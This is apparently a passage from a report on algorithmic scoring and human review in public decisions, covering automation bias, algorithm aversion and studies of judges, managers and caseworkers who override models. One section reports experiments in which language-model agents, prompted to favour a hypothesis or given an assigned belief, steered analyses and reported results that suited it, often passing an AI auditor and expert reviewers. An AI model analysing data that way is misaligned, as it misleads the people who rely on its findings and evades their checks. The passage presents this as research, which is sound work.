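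Singh and Castillo had to make many other choices before their program could search for a model. They adopted the justice department's definition of reoffending, which is entering prison for a new sentence within five years. They chose which years of data to train on, which whole numbers the program could use as weights, and which groups to compare, with age groups split at 30. They limited each initial search to four hours, and the program ran out of time before it could prove it had found the best model.

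People may also have to choose among the models that a search finds. Marx and colleagues tried to break ties between models trained on the COMPAS data by favouring equal accuracy across ethnic groups, but 102 models were still within one percentage point of the best on that criterion.

A dispute over the American lender Upstart shows how hard it can be to agree on whether two models are equally good. Black and colleagues describe how a civil rights law firm, under an agreement between Upstart and the civil rights organisation NAACP, looked for a model that predicted about as well as Upstart's but disadvantaged Black applicants less. The firm tried many combinations of features and found a fairer model that performed somewhat worse. It considered the loss acceptable, but American law has no exact rule for how much worse a model may perform and still count as equivalent. The search also took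 so long that Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished.

### Language-model agents as analysts

An analyst can also ask an agent built on a language model to make some of the choices that conventional model selection leaves to her. The agent can clean the data, decide what to do with blank fields, choose a method, write the code and report the result. Two experiments in 2026 tested how much the results depend on the agent and the wording of the request.

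Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three datasets, including the one on red cards, each with a hypothesis and an exact statement of the quantity to estimate. Each agent ran on one of four language models from the Claude and Qwen families and received one of five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, and two told the agent to look for evidence in its favour. A separate AI auditor, which ran on one of the same four models, read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 67% of the runs.

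Agents with the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions. Agents given the strongest instructions to look for support found it much more often than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. The gap was 34 percentage points for a hypothesis about television news and political views, and 66 points for one about whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were looking for support and just over a fifth of the rest, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

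In the other experiment, assigning agents a belief was enough to change their results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that they held one of two opposing views, and asked them all to analyse the data rigorously. One of the four questions was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, those for and against immigration differed by 2.8 percentage points in their average estimate of how welfare support changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. The agents reproduced 72% of that gap. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

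The way the agents worked may explain why Miao and colleagues found a larger effect of belief. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results before deciding what to try next, and then reported one of the 100. The results of pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents explored. When the basic model linked immigration to lower welfare support, an anti-immigration agent treated this as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed the link to differences between countries and adjusted for them. When choosing which result to report, the agents also tended to pick ones that suited their assigned beliefs.

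*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that repeated runs with the same instructions and settings produced different results, though it tested only one task on one dataset and did not let the models correct their code. It recommends many runs, with language models from at least two providers.

Similar problems can arise earlier, when a language model labels text. The benefits office might use one to read old case notes and mark which errors were deliberate, because its database has no record of dishonesty. Bertran and colleagues cite research by Baumann and others showing that the choice of language model and prompt can systematically bias the conclusions drawn from such labels.

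### Checking the agent's choices

The agents in both experiments with personas worked without supervision, so neither experiment measured how often people at work check an agent's choices. Miao and colleagues did, however, test whether experts could spot a problem in a summary of the chosen analysis. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each of 40 analyses without knowing that an agent had produced it. A majority found no major error in 31 of them, including analyses from both sides of each question. The reviewers agreed only weakly, so their approval depended partly on who reviewed the analysis.

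A checklist of common choices would also miss some. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work were not on their fixed list, and in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

A checker therefore needs to know what else the agent tried. Miao and colleagues propose running many agents on the same question and recording every analysis, so that a reader can see how unusual the reported one is. Their "m-value" is the probability that another analysis path would give a result at least as extreme. Of the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5% of the range the agents produced. This does not prove that those teams searched for a striking result, because human analysts may consider sensible options that agents overlook.

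An analyst who uses an agent to build a scoring model can still test the model on new cases. But if the agent dropped every file with a blank result from both the original data and the test cases, the test would not reveal the omission. She could also run the agent many times and list the applicants whose flag changes between runs. Miao and colleagues' analyses cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes each, so 100 runs at that price would cost about $168. Because runs are so cheap, she could also keep running the agent until it produced a model that her managers liked, so she should save the prompts and results of every run.

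## How reviewers read a score, and why they defer to it

When a reviewer at the benefits office opens a flagged file, she first has to judge how likely the flag is to be right. Suppose the analyst has improved the model, so that the 1,000 applications it flags this year contain 300, rather than 200, of the 500 errors.

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
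| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A flagged application has a 3 in 10 chance of containing an error. The system wrongly flagged 700 people and missed 200 errors among the 9,000 applications it did not flag, about 1 in 45.

The same table can be accurately described in ways that sound quite different. The supplier might say that the system is 91% accurate, since it is right about 300 flagged applications and 8,800 unflagged ones. A manager might say that it catches 60% of errors, or that a flagged application is six times as likely as an average one to contain an error. But a reviewer who has heard the 91% figure may take it for the chance that a flagged application contains an error, which is only 30%. Most of the 91% comes from correct applications that the system did not flag.

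Even 30% is an average over everyone the system flagged, and the cleaner's score is 0.12. A reviewer who sees only the word "flagged" cannot tell the cleaner from someone with a score of 0.60. If the reviewer assumes the average, they will estimate the cleaner's risk at more than twice her score.

### Labels, colours and reasons

The office can show the reviewer the number, a label such as "high risk", a coloured bar or a list of reasons. "High risk" is defensible for the cleaner, because a 12% chance of an error is more than twice the average of 5%. But the label leaves out that comparison, and a reviewer could easily read it as "probably contains an error" when 88 in 100 such applications contain none.

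Colour-coding scores hides some differences in risk and exaggerates others. If the office marks scores up to 0.30 in amber and higher ones in red, applications at 0.29 and 0.31 look different although their risks are almost the same, while applications at 0.31 and 0.80 look alike. If reviewers then spend most of their time on red files, the boundary between amber and red becomes a second cut-off. Managers who set the first cut-off by weighing the consequences of each kind of mistake may have left the second to whoever designed the screen.

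A list of reasons, such as "irregular earnings, two employers", has a clearer use, because a reviewer who learns why the cleaner's earnings vary knows which part of the score to doubt. But she may treat the reasons as further evidence when the score already reflects them. If irregular earnings double the odds of an error, the cleaner's 12% already includes that doubling, and a reviewer who doubles the odds again will arrive at about 21%. The list may also omit whatever lowered the score.

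*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even though the AI's suggestions were correct.

An experiment on identifying aircraft suggests that describing a system as well tested can change how people use it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained in some rounds, and as still in testing in others.

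Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they believed the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they did not. Members of the public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds, which is no real difference. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was correct, so the description of the adviser carried no information about the quality of the advice. A reviewer who sees "validated model" at the top of her screen is in a similar position if she cannot check what the validation involved.

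### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can improve on the score only if she has information the model lacks or interprets the model's inputs better than the model does.

Suppose the reviewers telephone all 1,000 flagged applicants. Of the 700 who made no error, 350 give an explanation that the reviewers can verify, such as an employer who pays late. Ten of the 300 whose applications contain an error also give one. The reviewers close these 360 files and investigate the other 640, which contain 290 errors. This raises the share of investigations that find an error from 30% to 45%, but the reviewers miss 10 errors.

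Reviewers without a telephone might also close 360 files because they feel they should close some. If they choose no better than at random, about 108 of the files they close will contain errors, and the error rate among the remaining 640 will still be only 30%.

Reviewers can also interpret the information they share with a model better than the model does. For example, a young man might leave the rent field blank on a form that shows he lives with his parents. A model that adds a fixed number of points for a blank field will raise his score, but a reviewer can see that his living situation explains the blank. A more flexible model could learn the same thing from enough examples.

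Agreeing with the system is therefore not in itself a fault. If managers want every application above the cut-off investigated, and a reviewer has nothing to add to the score, she should confirm every flag she receives. Seven in ten of those investigations will find nothing, and she may seem to be approving flags automatically, but she has no way to tell in advance which ones those will be. Her deference is a mistake when she fails to use evidence against the flag that was in the file or that she could easily have obtained.

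### Automation bias and its two errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers distinguish two resulting errors: commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning.

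A reviewer at the benefits office would commit the first error if she confirmed the flag on the cleaner's file even though it included a letter from the cleaner's employer about late wages. Omission errors would happen among the 9,000 unflagged applications, for which a clerk still has to set up payments. One of them gives the monthly rent as 6,500 euros, obviously with a zero too many. The clerk would have queried it before the office had a model, but now he assumes that the system would have caught anything serious.

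The idea comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better. Half of the 80 student participants had the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

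*Automation*, a NASA study, compared performance on the same simulator events with and without an aid. It found that the omission errors came from having the aid, not from a general tendency to complacency. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it did not fail.

Whether people do better with an aid depends on how often it is right. Suppose people handle 90% of events correctly on their own, 95% when the aid is right and 60% when it is wrong. The aid then has to be right about 86% of the time before it improves their results. If the events it gets wrong are also the most dangerous, it has to be right even more often.

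### How far experts move towards the machine

Students in a simulator have little at stake and little experience, so evidence from people doing their own jobs is also useful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

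The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side, while in 29 others an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. By this count the AI led to slightly more new errors than corrections, though a gap of nine could easily be chance. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

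These two results are compatible because an expert can move a short distance and still cross a threshold. Researchers measure such movement as the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, she has also moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one without adopting the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues found similar weights in their statistical model of the final estimate, with 0.55 on the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's.

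They call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to information one has been given. But they acknowledge that going halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, and that people usually go only about 30% of the way. Giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half therefore doesn't prove bias. Experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when those were poor, though by less, and this is better evidence of bias.

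The 7% is also hard to interpret. The researchers divided by all 560 aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among estimates where an expert could have made this error must be higher. But no group repeated the task without the AI, and in some of the 38 changes experts may have been disagreeing with their own judgement from two weeks earlier. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%, and that a meta-analysis found that wrong advice from a decision-support system increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

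### Saved effort

The simplest explanation for deference is that checking takes work. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 online workers, who each had to find greenhouse gas emissions in ten tables taken from company reports. Each screen showed a figure, "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to flag wrong figures, and the others also had to correct them.

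Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats this finding, but the full results are less gloomy because these participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have discouraged corrections whether or not they were warranted.

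The benefits office would face the same trade-off if it required a written reason for closing a flagged file but none for confirming one. Reviewers would probably close fewer files. That would be a loss if most of the files they stopped closing belonged to innocent people, and a gain if the reviewers had been guessing.

In this experiment, participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule. Laziness does not explain all the missed errors, because someone who does not understand a rule cannot see that a figure breaks it, however hard she tries. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either, though it was only £0.75. No group worked without suggestions, so the researchers could not measure how many of these errors people would have made anyway.

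### Divided attention

Most research on automation bias has linked it to multitasking, as in a pilot's work. A busy person may stop checking the other instruments, notice that they conflict with the computer but explain the conflict away, or look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. These three lapses look the same in the records, because in each case she followed the computer.

Time pressure did not change how often the pathologists followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one. This happened 19 times with the ten-second limit and 19 times without it. Their average error in those cases was larger with the limit, at about 28 percentage points compared with about 19, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the pathologists relied more on the AI overall when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), their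 reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

A countdown also differs from the time pressure of an ordinary working day. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases. The same is true of a reviewer with forty files on her desk, but unlike someone working against a countdown, she can choose which files to hurry.

### Trust in the machine

People may also defer because they believe the system is better than they are. A week before the emissions task, Beck and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes to AI and automation. Participants with more favourable attitudes later let more wrong figures through and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors, but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain their results. Fewer than half of the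 participants had also taken the survey.

To test whether trust came mainly from experience with the system, the researchers made the first three figures all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. Perhaps people relied on opinions of AI they already held, or perhaps they checked each table afresh. Three tables may also be too few to change how much people trust the system.

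The pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI, and so did those who felt surer of their unaided estimates. But those who felt surer of an estimate made with the AI's help had tended to rely on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in her decision is poor evidence that she reached it herself.

### Fear of blame

If a reviewer closes a flagged file and the applicant turns out to have hidden a second job, her name is on the decision and her manager can ask why she overruled the system. If she confirms the flag and the investigator finds nothing, the case is one of 700 like it and nobody asks her to explain it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and letting a flag stand may feel more like inaction. The Dutch food inspectors who used INSPECT had another reason to defer, because they needed a supervisor's permission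 to depart from its result.

Accountability could also have the opposite effect, by making people check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots of modern aircraft with screen-based cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

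The same pilots tended to remember seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. A reviewer's written reasons may therefore be unreliable evidence that she checked a file. She may honestly recall a suspicious bank statement that was not in the file because it would have fitted the flag.

### Algorithm aversion

People also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer their own or another person's judgement even when the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

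Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than people overall. Reviewers at the benefits office seem likely to react the same way. If ten reviewers share the flags equally, each handles 100 flagged applications a year, of which 30 contain errors and 70 don't. A random 100 applications would contain only five errors, but a reviewer who sees 70 false alarms might still reasonably conclude that the system is useless.

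In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues recorded algorithm aversion whenever the AI was right and a participant did not switch to its answer. They report this for 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, far above the rates at which people followed wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. They are based on about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, which suggests that they include participants who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

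Low deference doesn't necessarily mean aversion either, because a reviewer who stands by her own judgement may distrust the system or may just be sure of her answer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

### Selective adherence

A reviewer may also trust the system about some people and not others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied this in experiments on public-sector decisions. In the first, participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias.

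They found none in a second experiment either, but they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

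The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. This experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm had harmed many families, and the researchers suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but selective adherence could also be weaker or less common than it appeared in the second experiment.

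When reviewers defer to the score more often for a stereotyped minority, the disparity can be hard to see. Suppose that 200 of 700 wrongly flagged applicants belong to the minority. Reviewers close 20% of the wrongful flags in that group and 40% in the larger group. They spare 240 people a needless investigation, and both groups are better off than if every flag had led to one. But the minority's share of needless investigations rises from 29% to 35%. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this increase, because it comes from the reviewers' decisions.

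### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. Skitka and colleagues compared people with and without an aid, which measures the effect of having advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with the same advice from a human expert. A participant who deferred equally to both would show no automation bias on their test, but reviewers who behave this way could still seldom disagree with a flag. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst (6.5% and 6.1% of rounds), and the difference among the public was also small. This suggests that people may often defer to advice whether or not it comes from a machine.

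How hard it is to find contrary evidence probably matters too. Researchers in the teacher experiments showed participants this evidence, whereas people in the cockpit had to keep looking for it while doing other things. The emissions task fits this pattern, since participants usually caught a mistyped digit they could see in the table but often missed an error they could catch only by understanding a rule. A reviewer who has to telephone an employer also has to look for the evidence, so their situation is more like the pilot's.

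Reviewers also seem less prone to automation bias when they have experience and a real stake in the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified five studies that found automation bias among online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of it, and the four studies that found none had also given experts realistic work. The survey suggests that online workers have little reason to check because they are paid to finish quickly, though Beck and colleagues' failed bonus is some evidence against that. With so few studies, other differences between the tasks could also explain the result. For example, many of the studies that found automation bias asked people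 to predict the future, which is hard for anyone.

The cadets did better than the public too. On the easier aircraft, which participants could see well enough to identify, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice and the public in 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only rounds where the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may be responsible but do not claim to have shown it. The cadets volunteered in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds, scoring 77% against the public's 52%, although the researchers adjusted for this.

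Finally, people may respond to how reliable a system has been. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. In the benefits office, reviewers see flags that are wrong seven times in ten and may learn to dismiss them, while the clerk handles unflagged applications, 44 in 45 of which are fine, and may learn not to check them. If so, the reviewers could develop algorithm aversion and the clerk automation bias. Experiments with ten tables or twenty images are too short to show whether people form such habits over a year.

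## What human judgement adds and what it costs

The experiments on reviewers mostly measured whether people followed advice. When officials override a system at work, researchers may also have records of what happened afterwards, which they can use to judge whether the overrides were a good idea. That depends on what information the officials had that the system lacked, and on what counts as a good result.

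### A fair test of an override

A reviewer who closes flagged files should be compared with a model that closes the same number, rather than one that closes none, because anyone who closes files will miss some errors. The benefits office's reviewers closed 360 flagged files, and missed 10 errors if they telephoned applicants or about 108 if they chose files at random. If the 360 flagged files with the lowest model scores contain 50 errors, closing those files would miss fewer errors than choosing at random but more than telephoning. The office should then use the scores to decide which files to close, unless reviewers can telephone applicants.

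In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied this kind of test to 62 bail judges in a large American city. Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free until trial. In this city, the law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scored these risks from facts such as the defendant's age and earlier arrests, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, they overrode 18% of its recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

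For each judge j, let M_j be the share of the defendants she released who then missed court or were arrested. Let M_s(j) be the share there would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. The effect of her discretion is

ΔM = M_j − M_s(j)

A strict judge and a lenient one can both have a ΔM of zero if they rank defendants the same way the algorithm does and differ only in how many they release. A positive ΔM means the judge is worse than the algorithm at identifying risky defendants.

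M_s(j) is hard to calculate because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that judges were assigned almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. For all defendants below a given score, they measured how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extrapolated the trend to a judge who released everyone. The results depend heavily on this extrapolation. Without it, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. However, other ways of extrapolating the trend gave similar results.

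On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 19 more defendants for a judge who releases 800. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues report that these judges' decisions were also fairer.

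A court that wanted to let only the good tenth of judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. The researchers could estimate the share of good judges, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones. The benefits office would find it even harder to identify good reviewers. A reviewer who closes 36 files a year might miss five errors one year and eight the next by chance, and the office would not know either number unless somebody investigated the files she had closed.

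### Having information and using it well

The better and worse judges had similar political affiliations and years of experience, although the worse ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the algorithm used. They seem to have differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that the judge has and the algorithm lacks. For example, judges saw a report on each defendant that included whether he was homeless and whether a court officer considered him a threat to a witness.

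To test this, the researchers trained a new model to imitate the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, so that it copied each judge's habits without her private information. The better judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that the extra facts helped them, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The worse judges gave too much weight to an address in another state and too little to the officer's warnings. After one of them heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, her release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

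The bail study tested a narrow form of human judgement, because the judges had extra facts but had not looked for them. They usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions.

The evidence on overrides is also discouraging in hiring, where managers can usually interview the applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red based on their answers to an online questionnaire. The 445 managers received the rating but could hire whom they liked. An exception was defined as hiring someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour, and managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

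The study's main measure of a hire was how long the person stayed, because half the workers left within about 99 days and the firms had paid for weeks of training. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average made hires whose tenure was 6% to 7% shorter. Introducing the test lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

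The researchers saw hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held, however, when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. In addition, people whom a manager passed over for a red applicant and then hired in a later month stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red hires. Managers might have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output, but where the firms recorded output per hour, exceptions did not noticeably raise it. The study compares averages across managers, so it does not show how many managers made good exceptions, and some exceptions by managers with poor averages may have been right.

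Angelova and colleagues review evidence from medicine, which is more mixed. Many doctors who departed from a guideline on irregular heartbeats did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not apply.

### When officials want something else

Bail judges had one legal aim, so researchers could tell whether an override served it, but sentencing judges have several aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep many low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison.

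The scores did influence judges. Offenders just below the cut-off, for whom the system recommended an alternative to prison, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders eligible for scoring with ineligible ones, before and after the change. They found that judges imprisoned about as many nonviolent offenders as before, with no reliable sign that fewer reoffended.

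Part of the reason is that judges overrode the scores of young people. Young offenders had high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. But judges have long been more lenient with the young, whom they consider less to blame. The scores made prison 4 percentage points more likely for young offenders relative to older ones. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

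These overrides look like mistakes when judged by reoffending, but they may have been correct given what a 19-year-old deserves. Stevenson and Doleac do not say what share of judges used their discretion well, which would require deciding how much leniency to the young is worth. They also suggest that earlier studies may have counted deliberate leniency as error and so overstated how badly judges predict. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis for groups defined by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. They found similar results, so such leniency probably does not explain why most bail judges did badly.

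### Cases where overrides helped

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. They could see information about the family and the allegation, so a badly mistaken score would sometimes have looked odd.

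Cheng, Stapleton and others later found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that staff reduced the bias by overriding them, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023). A smaller racial gap does not prove that staff chose the right families to investigate, but it shows that discretion does not always add prejudice. But Albright (2023) found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, bail judges followed the advice unevenly, and the gap in lenient bail between Black and White defendants with the same scores widened.

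University advisers have the best opportunity to learn things that a model does not know. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a trial at Georgia State University that randomly assigned 1,037 students to ordinary advice or an intensive programme. In the programme, software warned advisers about students at risk, and five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with 520 students over four years, or about ten per student. The programme's students had a six-year graduation rate about 7% higher than the others. This is the effect of the whole programme, including the extra attention, and the ten other institutions in the trial saw no significant gain.

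The researchers tested whether the advisers' own judgement mattered by checking whether an adviser's action was related to a student's later results among students with similar recorded features. If it was, the adviser had probably picked up on something outside those features. By this test, about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers also mentioned money troubles, career plans and family circumstances in their notes, which supports this finding.

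The test cannot show that the interventions worked. An adviser who sends every student with money troubles to the same useless workshop would pass it, because money troubles also affect grades. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no analysis of such records can determine whether the interventions worked without an experiment. They also lacked the historical risk scores, so some of what looked like private information may have come from the software.

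The software could flag students at risk of dropping out, but it could not determine whether a student needed a loan, a different course or a talk with her instructor. The advisers were therefore not duplicating the algorithm's task as the bail judges were. A benefits reviewer who treats a flag as a reason to telephone is in a similar position to the advisers, while one who only confirms or closes files using the same records is doing the same task as the model.

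Experiments suggest that this difference matters. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. A pair can fall short of that standard and still do better than the person alone, as the pathologists in the previous section did on average. Working together tended to improve on the better of the two when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better. Pairs also fell short in decision tasks, but did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Balakrishnan and others, cited by Schechtman and colleagues, identify one reason pairs fall short. People tend to blend their own view with the algorithm's, so they rely on it too much when they know better and too little when they don't.

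### The case against discretion

We cannot tell from averages whether an applicant is entitled to a human decision, or whether officials should have the power to make one. Suppose a widow applies for benefits. Her bank statement shows a cash deposit of 3,000 euros, and the form has no place to explain it. Neighbours collected the money for her husband's funeral, and she has since paid it to the undertaker. Of every 100 applicants with a deposit like hers, 25 conceal income, so the model scores her at 0.25 and flags her.

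If caseworkers decide what to do about the widow's deposit, the result will depend on who gets her file. One telephones her, another sends an investigator, and a third, whose own father died last year, guesses at once that the money is a funeral collection. The same official can also be inconsistent over time. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The model would treat every applicant with such a deposit alike, but because it cannot tell a funeral collection from undeclared wages, it would flag every bereaved person who deposits one. Discretion helps a widow whose file reaches the third caseworker, and leaves the others no worse off than if the office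 investigated every flag.

A prejudiced caseworker could do more harm. She might believe someone who says a cash deposit came from a church collection but doubt someone who says the same of a mosque. The model could have the same fault if past investigators looked harder at cash deposits in certain districts, but an analyst can test it on thousands of files in an afternoon. Testing caseworkers is possible, as Amsterdam showed, but the analyst must wait until they have decided enough cases for a pattern to show.

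The caseworker's decision may be no easier to inspect than the model's. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), argues that opacity does not usefully distinguish machines from people, since other people's minds are opaque too. If the caseworker writes "explanation not credible", she may be concealing her real reason or may not know it. With the model, an analyst can remove the deposit from the widow's features and see the score drop from 0.25 to, say, 0.06. That would show that the model flagged her because of the deposit, but not whether the deposit was income, which is what she wants to discuss.

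### The case for it

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) defends human involvement as a way to secure individual justice, the ideal that officials should judge each case on its own merits. Many people seem to share this ideal. Huq quotes an earlier study by Binns and others in which some participants thought that using past data to make an important decision about someone was unfair in itself.

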